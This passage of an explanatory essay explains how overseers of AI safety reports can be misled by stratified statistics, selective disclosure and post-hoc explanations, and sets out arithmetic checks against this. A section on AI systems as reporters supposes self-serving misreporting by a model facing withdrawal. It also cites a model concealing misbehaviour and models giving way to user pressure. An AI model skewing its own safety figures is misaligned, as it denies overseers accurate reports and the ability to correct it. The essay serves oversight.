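A reviewer can apply a label like this without being dishonest. Knowing that a run ended badly, they may notice complications they would have overlooked in a successful one. But hindsight normally shrinks a difference between systems without reversing it. Suppose the reviewer calls 98 percent of safe runs ordinary and 98 percent of unsafe runs complicated, for both systems alike. A still has the higher safe rate, by 98.7 to 97.0 percent on ordinary cases and 3.0 to 1.3 percent on complicated ones, though its lead falls from 20 points to less than 2 in each category. A reversal occurs only if the reviewer treats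 the two systems' cases differently or a few exceptions happen to favor it by chance. Here it could easily be chance, because there are only four exceptions.

### Searching for a fair-looking result

A reporter with plenty of data can search the labels it already has instead of inventing one. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways of doing this when checking an algorithm for discrimination. Analysts can keep one measure of fairness and add or drop groups until they get the result they want, or keep the groups and try different measures. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result is statistically significant. A fairness hacker may instead want a result that isn't significant, since a company usually hopes to find no significant discrimination.

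To show how easily chance produces apparent bias, Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was right 75 percent of the time. They built in no bias, but some attributes still showed large gaps between groups and others showed none. Testing even 20 unrelated attributes at the usual 5 percent threshold gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

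They then trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care patients use, and checked it for bias with 12 measures. For race, 4 measures pointed to bias against white people and 8 to bias against black people. For widowhood, 2 pointed to bias against widowed people and 10 to bias against everyone else.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend wider margins of error for anyone who tests many attributes. In the survey data, a measure called equal opportunity differed by 12.1 points between the racial groups, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.8 points. After a correction for all 134 attributes in the data, the interval included zero, so the difference was no longer significant. The correction protects against false alarms, but a company that wants to find nothing could test 133 irrelevant attributes alongside race so that the correction hides a real difference. The correction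 is therefore safe only if the analyst also has to justify the list of attributes, which Meding and Hagendorff recommend doing before the analysis.

The best-known dispute over which measure to use concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica objected that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the developer, answered that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often.

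Both claims can be true when one group reoffends more often overall. Imagine that in both groups, 60 percent of people with a high score reoffend and 20 percent of people with a low score do, but half of the first group has a high score and only a quarter of the second does. Then a third of the first group's non-reoffenders have a high score, compared with a seventh of the second group's. The scores act as strata here, and the groups have the same reoffending rate within each stratum but a different mix of scores. Meding and Hagendorff call COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but add that they can't say either side did it intentionally. Leaving intent open is safer than calling it hacking, because each side had a defensible measure.

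### Why readers should distrust silence

Economists have an argument that a reporter gains nothing by hiding a bad figure. In a simple example, a company's figure can be any whole number from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), all equally likely, and the company can publish the true number or say nothing. If every company kept silent, readers would guess the average, 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. Once they publish, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, so readers lower their guess to 2, and companies with a 3 publish too. The guess falls to 1.5, companies with a 2 publish, and only those with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and it forces full disclosure because sceptical readers take silence as bad news.

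The argument depends on readers knowing that the company has a figure. If half of all companies never calculated it, a company may be silent because it has nothing to publish, and the best guess at a silent company's figure is about 2.6. Companies with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies with no figure, and only companies with at least a 3 gain by publishing. This is probably usual for safety reports, since an overseer rarely knows whether a company has ever split its crashes by weather or its refusals by language. Unravelling can also fail when disclosure is costly.

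Even when readers know that a figure exists, they aren't suspicious enough when a reporter leaves it out. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran the game in a laboratory with numbers from 1 to 5. One player saw the number and could show or hide it, and the other had to guess it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second if it was accurate. Players with a 1 or a 2 showed it only 16.5 percent of the time. When they hid it, the guesses stayed close to 3, the middle of the range, as if hiding a number gave no clue to its value.

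In another version, players had two numbers and could show both, one or neither. A guesser who sees one number and one blank has an obvious reason for suspicion, and in theory a single blank can only hide a 1. Players did disclose more. They showed 33.4 percent of their 1s and 2s, double the earlier share, and 65 percent of all their numbers, up from 57.2 percent. But the guessers became no more sceptical. Farina and Leccese asked players for their beliefs and found that those with two numbers had expected more suspicion than they met. A company that publishes its rate for harmful requests but omits its rate for harmless ones might likewise raise no extra suspicion.

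### Choosing among many true figures

A reporter with many breakdowns to choose from can publish one of them instead of staying silent. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied this kind of choice with 414 students. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls were marked A, 25 percent B, 20 percent C and 10 percent D. The yellow urn had these proportions reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this estimate was, and receivers earned more, on average, the more accurate it was.

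Senders could not fake a ball, just as an honest reporter doesn't fake a figure. The balls correspond to the breakdowns a reporter could calculate, and the limit on how many a sender may show corresponds to the reporter publishing only a few. The table gives the probabilities when a sender may show one ball and always picks the best.

| Balls to choose from | Chance of having an A, red urn | Chance of having an A, yellow urn | Probability of red after an A |
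|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 50% |

An A is strong evidence for the red urn when the sender has only one ball, but almost none when the sender chooses from 50, because nearly every sender then has an A to show.

Receivers only partly understood this. When an A came from a single ball, their average estimate of the chance of red was 82 percent, which was exactly right. When the sender had chosen the A from 50 balls, their average estimate was 64 percent. Not all senders were fully selective, so an A still carried some information. But even allowing for this, receivers who saw one of 50 balls overestimated the chance of red by about 10 percentage points on average.

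When senders could show every ball they had, they showed only about two-thirds of them. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled between 95 and 100 percent of the available places, because they nearly always had something good to show. With that much choice, a rule requiring them to fill every place would have changed almost nothing. For the same reason, requiring every safety report to contain one breakdown would do little if the company could choose which one.

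Requiring more breakdowns helps only if there aren't too many to choose from. Farina and colleagues used the correlation between receivers' estimates and the true colour to measure how much receivers learned. With 10 balls, raising the limit from one to three increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. But someone with 50 balls can usually find three good ones, and there the correlation was 0.23 with one ball and 0.15 with three, a difference that could be due to chance.

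A minority of senders avoided misleading the receiver by showing their best balls when the urn was red but often showing bad ones when it was yellow. In the sessions where senders showed three of 50 balls, 17 percent did this, and they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the most selective group. Some reporters may be similarly reluctant to mislead, but this experiment suggests that they would gain less as a result.

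The comparison with safety reports is imperfect. Breakdowns of the same data overlap, so 50 of them give less choice than 50 separate balls. Partners also changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation, while a company reports to the same regulator year after year. On the other hand, receivers always knew how many balls the sender had seen. Farina and colleagues show that the main predictions still hold in a simple version of the theory when receivers don't know this number. But people who don't correct enough for selection when they know its extent seem unlikely to do better when they have to guess it.

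### Explaining data that readers already have

A reporter who publishes everything can still choose how to explain the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who can't change the facts but can offer an interpretation after seeing them. In their model, readers accept the new interpretation if it makes the known data more probable than their old one did.

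In a working paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) describe an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the chance of success has been constant gives the next company a 57 percent chance. The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the forecast to 80 percent. These five results had a probability of 1.7 percent if the chance was constant and 8.3 percent if it changed at that point. The investor therefore accepts this story, even though the chance really was constant. An AI company could make the same argument about an agent that failed two monthly audits and then passed three.

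The story fits five times as well partly because the entrepreneur chose the dividing line after seeing the results. The line could have gone in any of four places. If the investor gives all four equal weight, the probability of the results given a change at some point is 3.8 percent, only 2.3 times their probability given no change. Starting from even odds between change and no change, the investor would then forecast 70 percent instead of 80.

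Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that readers don't correct for an explanation having been chosen after seeing the data, and point out that even social scientists find this hard to do. Persuasion is still limited in their model, because an interpretation that makes the data look unsurprising also gives readers less reason to change their minds. Reporters have the most scope to persuade readers of a false explanation when the data are very random, as counts of rare incidents usually are. A longer record can increase that scope, because it offers more places to divide the data. Competition between reporters doesn't reliably protect readers, since it favours explanations that fit the past too closely and tends to leave readers believing roughly what they believed before.

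Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with advisers and investors who saw the same ten years of results for an imaginary company. Everyone knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success might have changed then. The adviser gave the investor a date for the change and the chance of success before and after it. In one illustration, the new executive took over in year 6 and had a 50 percent chance of success each year. An adviser who wants to sound optimistic puts the change in year 3 and claims a 72 percent chance. Moving the date credits the new executive with more of the good years, just as moving a category boundary can improve a stratum's result.

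Advisers did adjust their explanations to fit the data, and investors believed the ones that fitted better, even when they knew that the adviser had no extra information. When investors had to choose between the true account and one that an adviser had made up, they chose the adviser's 49 percent of the time. Ten results may be too few to tell the two apart, but many safety trends are based on ten or fewer. Barron and Fries also tried three changes intended to protect investors, and none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

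In theory, a reporter can do still more by combining the two methods. In Ji's *Consistency and Strategic Disclosure in Model-based Persuasion*, a persuader first shows part of the data, along with an interpretation that will make the rest look good. For example, a company might publish only the months in which its agent reported no errors of its own, and add that a dangerous agent would never report any. When the other months come out, each reported error seems to prove that the agent is safe. This works in Ji's model because the readers never consider why the company wants them to accept its interpretation, but few real overseers are that naive.

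### AI systems as reporters

An AI system that summarises safety data for its overseers can try far more breakdowns than a human analyst has time for. In the urn experiment, this would be like choosing from more balls while the receiver still saw only one or three. A misleading summary could have three possible explanations, each of which would produce a different pattern of error.

| Explanation | Expected errors | Evidence from the two benchmarks below |
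|---|---|---|
| Inability | In any direction, and fewer with hints | Strong, for older models |
| Compliance | Towards the result the user wants | Indirect and mixed |
| Self-serving choice | Towards a result that benefits the model, even against the user's wishes | Neither benchmark tests for it |

The evidence of inability comes from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models on data sets with built-in statistical traps. In the data sets for Simpson's paradox, a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. The easiest version of the question names age as the variable to adjust for and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present, while the hardest gives no hints.

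The benchmark reports one score for Simpson's paradox and selection bias together. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 41 out of 100, and 62 when it could write and run code. GPT-4.1 rose from 17 to 47 with code. Scores also depended heavily on hints. Across all the traps in the benchmark, o4-mini scored 61 on the easiest questions and 18 on the hardest without code, and 57 and 33 with it. (Answers can earn partial credit, so these scores aren't the percentages of traps that the model noticed.) The results without hints matter most for oversight, because an overseer who knows which variable to name in a hint has already found the problem.

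Given real data on research grants in the Netherlands, all the models that Du and colleagues tested also wrongly attributed the difference in success rates to gender bias or Simpson's paradox. The name of a drink determined whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged it beneficial ("HealthPlus") or harmful ("UltraSugar"), whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, so it was wrong whenever the drink was harmful. Stratum names such as "routine" and "high-risk" could similarly influence an AI system's summary.

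All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Models also seem to do better when someone describes the problem in words. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* tested whether five models could judge if reasoning about cause and effect was sound in 304 short stories. GPT-5.2 was right about 88 percent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo 98 percent. But the stories already contained the relevant facts, which an analyst with raw data would have to find.

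The same study has some evidence on compliance. Its summary says that even leading models often gave in when a user argued for the flawed reasoning, but its detailed results show almost no effect on most of them. Telling a model that it was probably wrong and should rethink had a much larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75 percent of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 97 to 27 percent. GPT-5.2 abandoned 13 percent of its correct answers and corrected 65 percent of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell only from 88 to 85 percent.

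Giving way to doubt differs from bending an analysis towards a result that the user wants. Closer evidence comes from the study's pilot experiments, where a model sometimes disputed the user's claim in its written reasoning but accepted it in its final answer. The model had already identified the problem in those cases, so inability can't explain its answer. But these were judgements about short stories, and neither benchmark gave a model raw data, told it which result the user hoped for and recorded whether it chose a different breakdown.

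Neither of them tests self-serving choice. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal misbehaviour is a reason to look for it, but hiding a forbidden exploit is different from choosing a flattering breakdown of accurate data. An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving a model the same figures under different descriptions. In one version, the figures would describe an unrelated product. In another, the user would ask for good news. In a third, the figures would be the model's own safety record, and a bad result would lead to its withdrawal. If the model chose a flattering breakdown only in the third version, inability and compliance would explain the choice poorly.

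### When new failures need new categories

A reporter often has a good reason to change its categories after seeing the data. AISI didn't need to count unsanctioned actions on the live internet until it tested agents with internet access, and METR needed a rule for cheating because models cheated. A company that kept its old list would have to put a new kind of failure under "other", where readers would probably miss it. Overseers who treated every late change as manipulation would encourage companies to keep their old lists.

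Choosing a category that makes the reporter look good after seeing the data is weak evidence of intent, even when another breakdown would have looked worse. Farina and colleagues note that identifying selection requires either direct evidence of intent, for example from an audit of how the reporter chose what to disclose, or a pattern across many reports that chance can't explain.

Even a well-intentioned reporter can produce an unreliable figure this way. If a company checks its robotaxi crashes under 20 conditions, each averaging one crash a year, there is a 32 percent chance that at least one condition will have four or more crashes in a given year. If there are four crashes in fog, a careful analyst will add a category for it. The next year there will probably be about one, and whatever the company did in the meantime will seem to have cut fog crashes by three-quarters.

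Meding and Hagendorff suggest that researchers label such findings as exploratory. The company could do the same with its fog category and measure the trend from the following year, leaving out the four crashes that led it to create the category.

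## Checks an overseer can run on the published figures

Overseers often have only the published table, but simple arithmetic on it can show whether a pooled rate fell because the stratum rates fell or because the mix changed. The invented AI agent is a good test case because its pooled rate of unsafe actions fell from 5.0 to 2.35 percent while the rates for routine and high-risk tasks both rose.

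### Adding up the strata

The events and exposure in the strata should each add up to the published total. They do in the agent's second quarter, where 27 unsafe actions in 1,800 routine tasks and 20 in 200 high-risk tasks make 47 in 2,000. If the strata contained only 1,900 tasks, the overseer would need to know what happened to the other 100 before comparing any rates.

Some reports give rates without counts. The pooled rate must then at least lie between the lowest and highest stratum rates, a test that Tesla's merged rate for manual driving failed. With only two strata, the rates also reveal the mix:

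high-risk share = (pooled rate − routine rate) ÷ (high-risk rate − routine rate)

First quarter: (5.0 − 1.0) ÷ (9.0 − 1.0) = 50%

Second quarter: (2.35 − 1.5) ÷ (10.0 − 1.5) = 10%

An overseer could therefore discover the shift away from high-risk tasks even if the company never mentioned it. But rounding can make the calculation wrong. If the rates are rounded to whole percentages, for example, the second share comes out as zero. With three or more categories, many different mixes of tasks fit the same rates. The overseer also can't calculate a margin of error without counts.

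Both sides of a comparison need to cover the same strata. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. The undefended runs faced all fifteen families of attacks but the defended runs faced only one, so the pooled figures made one defence appear to raise the rate of harm to 41.7 percent. Against that one family, GPT-4o had a harm rate of 47.7 percent without a defence, and every defence lowered it, the strongest to 6.8 percent. The comparison flips within that family, but the other fourteen have no defended runs, so this falls short of a full reversal.

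A growing "other" category is another warning sign. Suppose the company had reported the agent's second quarter like this:

| Second quarter | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Routine | 27 of 1,800 (1.5%) |
| High-risk | 12 of 150 (8.0%) |
| Other | 8 of 50 (16.0%) |

The figures still add up to 47 of 2,000, but the high-risk rate now seems to have fallen from 9.0 to 8.0 percent. The overseer can test this by moving the "other" tasks back. If all 50 were high-risk, the high-risk rate rose to 10.0 percent. If all 50 were routine, the high-risk rate fell, but the routine rate nearly doubled, to 1.9 percent. The company may have had a good reason to set these tasks apart, but until it describes them, the overseer can't tell which rate got worse.

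### Holding the mix fixed

The next step is to compute a standardised rate. The first quarter's equal mix gives the second quarter a rate of 5.75 percent instead of 2.35, and the overseer could also apply the second quarter's mix to both quarters:

| Mix applied to both quarters | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half high-risk | 5.0% | 5.75% | +0.75 points |
| One-tenth high-risk | 1.8% | 2.35% | +0.55 points |

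With any fixed mix, the rise is between 0.5 and 1.0 points. The choice of mix matters more for the relative increase, which is 15 percent with the first mix and 31 percent with the second, so a report that gives only the percentage should say which mix it used. When some strata improve and others get worse, as in the sycophancy test with scaffolds, whether the overall rate rises or falls can depend on the mix.

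The mix of categories has little effect on the overall rate when the rates within the categories are similar. In *The Flaw of Averages*, for example, scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, hardly changed after rebalancing.

### Dividing the change between mix and rates

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the total change into a part due to the mix and a part due to the stratum rates. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* traces the method to earlier methods of standardisation. Health researchers still use it. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* applies it to breast cancer in Danish regions, and *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses it to allow for changes in mothers' ages and the number of multiple births.

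For the mix part, multiply each stratum's change in share by its average rate over the two periods, and add up the results:

| | Change in share | Average rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 50% to 90%: +0.4 | 1.25% | +0.50 points |
| High-risk | 50% to 10%: −0.4 | 9.50% | −3.80 points |
| Mix part | | | −3.30 points |

For the rate part, multiply each stratum's change in rate by its average share:

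| | Change in rate | Average share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1.0% to 1.5%: +0.5 points | 0.7 | +0.35 points |
| High-risk | 9.0% to 10.0%: +1.0 points | 0.3 | +0.30 points |
| Rate part | | | +0.65 points |

The two parts, −3.30 and +0.65 points, add up to −2.65 points, the whole fall from 5.0 to 2.35 percent. The rate part, +0.65, is the average of the two standardised changes, +0.75 and +0.55.

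Using averages is a convention, and Kitagawa also described a three-part version that takes the first quarter as the baseline. It gives −3.20 for the mix, +0.75 for the rates and −0.20 for the two changing together. The last part is negative because high-risk tasks became more dangerous while becoming rarer. A reporter who wanted the agent to look better could add the −0.20 to the rate part, lowering it to +0.55. The choice makes little difference here, but it can matter when both the mix and the rates change a lot.

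The rows of the mix table make sense only as a sum. The routine row doesn't mean that extra routine tasks raised the pooled rate by half a point, because each one replaced a high-risk task. The same caution applies to *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024*. Dengue became more common in every age group, which alone would have raised the overall rate by about 44 cases per 100,000 people. The rate rose by only about 25, because children, who catch dengue most, became a smaller share of the population. People over 45 catch dengue least, so their growing share helped lower the overall rate, even though their entry in the mix column is +3.

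Percentages are confusing when the two parts of a change have opposite signs. The mix accounts for 125 percent of the agent's fall and the rates for −25 percent, which is correct but hard to read. Ignoring the signs is worse, because "84 percent of the change came from the mix" suggests that the other 16 percent was also an improvement. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, withdrew a claim of this kind, which credited about 95 percent of the improvement to lower death rates within each band of birthweight. Between 2015 and 2025 deaths fell by 7.56 per 1,000, made up of −8.01 from the lower rates and +0.45 from a less favourable mix of birthweights.

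The Kazakhstan researchers also repeated the division after pooling several years at each end of the period, because the smallest babies are few and their death rate varies a lot by chance. The lower rates still explained most of the fall, but the mix part changed sign, from +0.45 to −0.91. The agent's figures are also sensitive to small changes in the counts. Two fewer unsafe actions among the 200 high-risk tasks would have cut the rate part from +0.65 to +0.35.

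A stratum can be very dangerous and still explain none of a change in the overall rate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* notes that poverty may differ greatly by race even if changes in racial composition explain little of its rise or fall between two years. If high-risk tasks had stayed at half of the total, the mix part would have been zero, however dangerous they were.

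### Cornfield's condition

An overseer may suspect a variable for which the company has published shares but no rates. A rule from the debate about smoking and lung cancer can show whether that variable could have a large enough effect to matter. Sceptics suggested that a hidden trait might both lead people to smoke and cause cancer. *Odds are the sign is right* (Knaeble and Chan, 2018) quotes the 1959 reply by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues that such a trait would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking was, and that nobody had found one.

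*Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) gives the exact rule for a variable with two values. Suppose one group's pooled rate is R times the other's. The variable can explain away the whole difference only if both of these hold:

- the more dangerous stratum is at least R times as common in the group with the higher rate
- the rate in that stratum is at least R times the rate in the other one

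Two extreme cases show why. If only high-risk tasks led to unsafe actions, and their rate stayed constant, the pooled rate would be proportional to the high-risk share. A fivefold difference in share could then produce a fivefold difference in the pooled rate, but no more. If one quarter had only high-risk tasks and the other only routine ones, the pooled rates would differ by the same factor as the two stratum rates. In every other case, the difference is smaller.

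The agent's pooled rate was 2.13 times as high in the first quarter as in the second. High-risk tasks were five times as common in the first quarter, and their rate was nine times the rate for routine tasks in that quarter and 6.7 times in the second. These last three ratios all exceed 2.13, so the change in the mix of tasks could explain the whole fall in the pooled rate.

Suppose the overseer instead suspects that a change in the mix of languages explains the fall in the rate, and the company reveals that tasks in languages other than English fell from 30 to 20 percent of the total. That is a ratio of 1.5, so language alone can't explain the whole fall in the rate, however dangerous those tasks are. An overseer can use the same rule to check a company's explanation for a rise. If an agent's rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent and the company blamed high-risk tasks, whose share rose from 20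 to 30 percent, the change in share could have raised the rate to 3 percent at most.

A variable can meet both of Cornfield's requirements and still be too weak. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) combines them into one limit. If the dangerous stratum is a times as common in one group and b times as dangerous as the other stratum, the largest ratio it can produce is

a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

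For the agent, the limit is 5 × 9 ÷ 13, or about 3.5, which is still above 2.13. The paper's example has a pooled ratio of 3 and a variable with a = 5.5 and b = 3.1. Both numbers are above 3, but the limit is 2.24, so the variable can't explain the difference.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a variable explains a difference. Knaeble and Chan generated random tables and found that, when Cornfield's condition held, only about 8 percent showed a full reversal, though standardising for the mix reversed the direction in about 35 percent. When the condition failed, fewer than 1 percent showed a full reversal. (These exceptions can occur because the rule assumes that the dangerous stratum is more common in the group with the higher rate, and the random tables didn't have to satisfy this.) A failed test therefore nearly rules out the variable as the explanation, while a passed one is a reason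 to ask for the rates in each stratum. The rule covers only one variable at a time, and several weak ones together might explain a difference that none could explain alone.

Cornfield's rule can work even without data on the variable. Among pregnancies with evidence of Zika infection, 5.1 percent led to a live-born baby with a birth defect, about 1.7 times the usual US rate. Knaeble and Chan conclude from a related condition that a lack of folic acid in the mothers' diets probably could not explain this. Cornfield's rule gives the answer more directly, because by their estimate a lack of folic acid multiplies the odds of a birth defect by no more than 1.4, which is less than 1.7.

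### Reversals that arise by chance

Even when the arithmetic is right, the rates may differ only by chance. The agent's standardised rate rose by 0.75 points, but the 95 percent interval is wide, from about −1.5 to +3 points, mainly because the second quarter had only 200 high-risk tasks. An overseer can therefore reject the fall in the pooled rate as evidence that the agent improved, but can't yet say that the agent got worse.

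The more strata a report uses, the more likely it is that chance will make the safer system look worse in at least one of them. Suppose that in each of ten strata, system A has a 5 percent chance of taking an unsafe action on a task and system B has a 4 percent chance. With 200 tasks per system in each stratum, B will look worse than A in any given stratum about 27 percent of the time. The chance that B looks worse in at least one of the ten is about 96 percent, so a critic of B could nearly always find such a stratum to cite.

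Bhatti and Vaddina studied this problem by comparing 19 models on 16 attacks, using data from HarmBench, a collection of attacks meant to make language models give harmful answers. In 43.8 percent of model pairs, the two models changed order on at least one attack. People often take such changes as evidence that each model has its own weak spots.

To see what chance alone would do, Bhatti and Vaddina ran a simulation in which every model was equally vulnerable to any given attack and faced each attack 139 times. In this simulation, 99.2 percent of model pairs changed order at least once. A high figure is expected because two equally vulnerable models are equally likely to do better on each attack. The chance that the same model does better on all 16 is about 1 in 33,000, ignoring ties.

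The paper's conclusion that "rank inversion is what sampling noise looks like" goes too far. Real models differ in overall vulnerability, and a much safer model will usually stay ahead on every attack. That alone could keep the observed figure far below 99.2 percent, whether or not some models also have their own weak spots. The comparison does show that a count of order changes is poor evidence for weak spots, because identical models would produce even more order changes.

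A second, more informative simulation in the same paper lets models differ in overall vulnerability and attacks differ in strength, but gives no model a special weakness to any attack. Bhatti and Vaddina then measured how much of the variation in success rates came from particular pairings of model and attack. On HarmBench the share was 18.5 percent, compared with about 6.5 percent expected from chance, so some models are especially vulnerable to particular attacks. On SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, the share was 20.3 percent, but chance would account for about 84 percent of that.

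*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports a similar count for 15 models on BenchHub, its collection of sorted benchmark questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5 percent) changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. This figure isn't comparable with the 43.8 percent for HarmBench, because each pair had only one chance to change order instead of 16. If all the models were equally good, about half of the pairs would change order between two subjects.

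Chance probably explains some of the 31 changes, mostly between models with nearly equal scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. The test used about 33,000 English questions in six subject areas. If the areas were of similar size, chance would move the gap between two models by a point or two, while models with similar overall scores typically differed by nearly 5 points within a subject. A language model assigned the subjects and was right about 87 percent of the time in validation tests. Its errors might even hide some changes, because random mislabelling makes two subjects look more alike. None of these 31 pairs can show a full reversal between the two subjects, because that would require the same model to lead in both.

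### Which coding agent is best at what

Both chance and the mix affect a comparison of AI coding agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 pull requests, which are code changes proposed to a project's maintainers. The table gives the share that maintainers accepted, first for the whole period and then for the 11 weeks when all five agents were active.

| Agent | Pull requests | Accepted, whole period | Accepted, same 11 weeks |
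|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 68.0% |

Codex has the highest acceptance rate for bug fixes (83.0 percent), Claude Code for documentation (92.3 percent) and new features (72.6 percent), and Cursor for tests (77.8 percent). But Claude Code submitted only 13 documentation pull requests, of which maintainers accepted 12, so one more rejection would have lowered its rate to 85 percent.

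Pinna and colleagues made 64 comparisons between pairs of agents, each within a single task, and only 6 differences remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Five of these are in bug fixes and one is in new features, and no agent beats Codex in any of them. The correction is strict, so it could have missed a real lead for Claude Code. Still, the evidence that different agents are best at different tasks is much weaker than it appears from the list of leaders.

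The mix of tasks doesn't explain Copilot's low acceptance rate either. Maintainers rejected 32.0 percent of its pull requests and 22.1 percent of Codex's, a ratio of 1.45. Copilot had the largest share of bug fixes, at 41.6 percent of its work, but across all agents maintainers rejected bug fixes only about 1.2 times as often as other tasks. By Cornfield's rule, that ratio would have to be at least 1.45 for bug fixes to account for the difference.

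Devin's low rate depends more on the period its data cover. The data begin in December 2024, months before those of most other agents, and Devin's acceptance rate climbed from about 60 to 80 percent over 32 weeks. Over the 11 shared weeks, it ties with Copilot. Devin's mix of tasks shifted towards new features, which maintainers accept less often than most other work, so the shift can't explain the climb. Even if every added feature had replaced the easiest kind of task, the shift would have lowered Devin's rate by less than 2 points.

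*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) compared the same five agents and also put Codex first in most tasks and Copilot last overall. But it gives Copilot an acceptance rate of 45 percent, compared with 68 percent in the study by Pinna and colleagues. Different rules for which pull requests count may explain the gap. Pinna and colleagues started with 33,596 pull requests and kept only those that were closed, came from projects with certain licences, and had a comment from someone other than the creator.

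### What these checks cannot find

An overseer running any of these checks has to accept the published strata as given. The invented labels "ordinary" and "complicated" put system B ahead in both strata, although system A handled more cases safely overall. The counts add up. Kitagawa's method divides B's deficit of 20 points into −21.2 from the mix of cases and +1.2 from the rates within strata, as if B had merely received harder cases. The label also passes Cornfield's test, because "complicated" cases were 1.58 times as common for B, while B's rate of unsafe cases was only 1.5 times A's. An overseer can't tell from the table that the developer chose the labels after seeing the outcomes.

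The checks also cannot find a stratum that the company never published. If the agent's unsafe actions had doubled for one customer and fallen for the rest, a table split by type of task might not show it. The overseer can use Cornfield's rule to work out how strong a missing variable would have to be to explain the result, but not whether one exists. The overseer needs the raw cases to search for one.

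The checks can't establish intent either. The agent's mix part of −3.30 points would be the same if a new customer had brought clerical work, if an update had moved jobs into a sealed-off copy, or if the company had kept high-risk tasks out of the log to improve its figures. To tell the three explanations apart, an overseer would need customer records, the update's release date and the rules for what the company logs.

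## Checks that need the raw data or a breakdown fixed in advance

An overseer with access to the raw cases can compute the breakdowns that a company left out of its report. If nearly all of them agree with the published one, the company's choice matters little. If they disagree, the overseer can find out which choices produced the published result.

### One published breakdown among forty

In this invented example, a company splits its agent's tasks by language and reports that the standardised rate of unsafe actions fell by 0.2 points between two quarters. The overseer obtains the raw cases and lists the choices behind that figure:

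| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Variable to split on | Type of task, customer, language, length of run, level of access |
| Fixed mix | First quarter's, second quarter's |
| Unsafe actions that count | All, only those that caused damage |
| Runs that staff stopped midway | Keep, leave out |

These options give 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 breakdowns. The rate rose in 36 of them and fell in 4. The company published the one with the second-largest fall.

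| Unsafe actions counted | Stopped runs | Breakdowns | Breakdowns showing a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Kept | 10 | 0 |
| All | Left out | 10 | 0 |
| Only those that caused damage | Kept | 10 | 0 |
| Only those that caused damage | Left out | 10 | 4 |

The four falls come from splitting by language or by length of run, with either mix. All four disappear if the overseer keeps the stopped runs. Staff often stop a run because the agent has just done something unsafe, so if they did this more often in the second quarter, leaving those runs out would make that quarter look better. The direction of the change depends on the breakdown, but this isn't a reversal in the strict sense.

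A company that picked a breakdown at random would show a fall only 10 percent of the time. That is some reason for suspicion, but companies don't pick at random, and this one may have split its figures by language for years because customers asked for that. The overseer should therefore ask when the company made each of the four choices.

The company might defend its figure by changing one choice at a time. Seven breakdowns differ from the published one in a single choice, and two of them (29 percent) show a fall. Of all 39 alternatives, only three (8 percent) do. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) found a smaller gap in published research. Across 267 claims, analyses with one changed choice supported the claim 36 percent of the time on average, compared with 30 percent for all the analyses tried.

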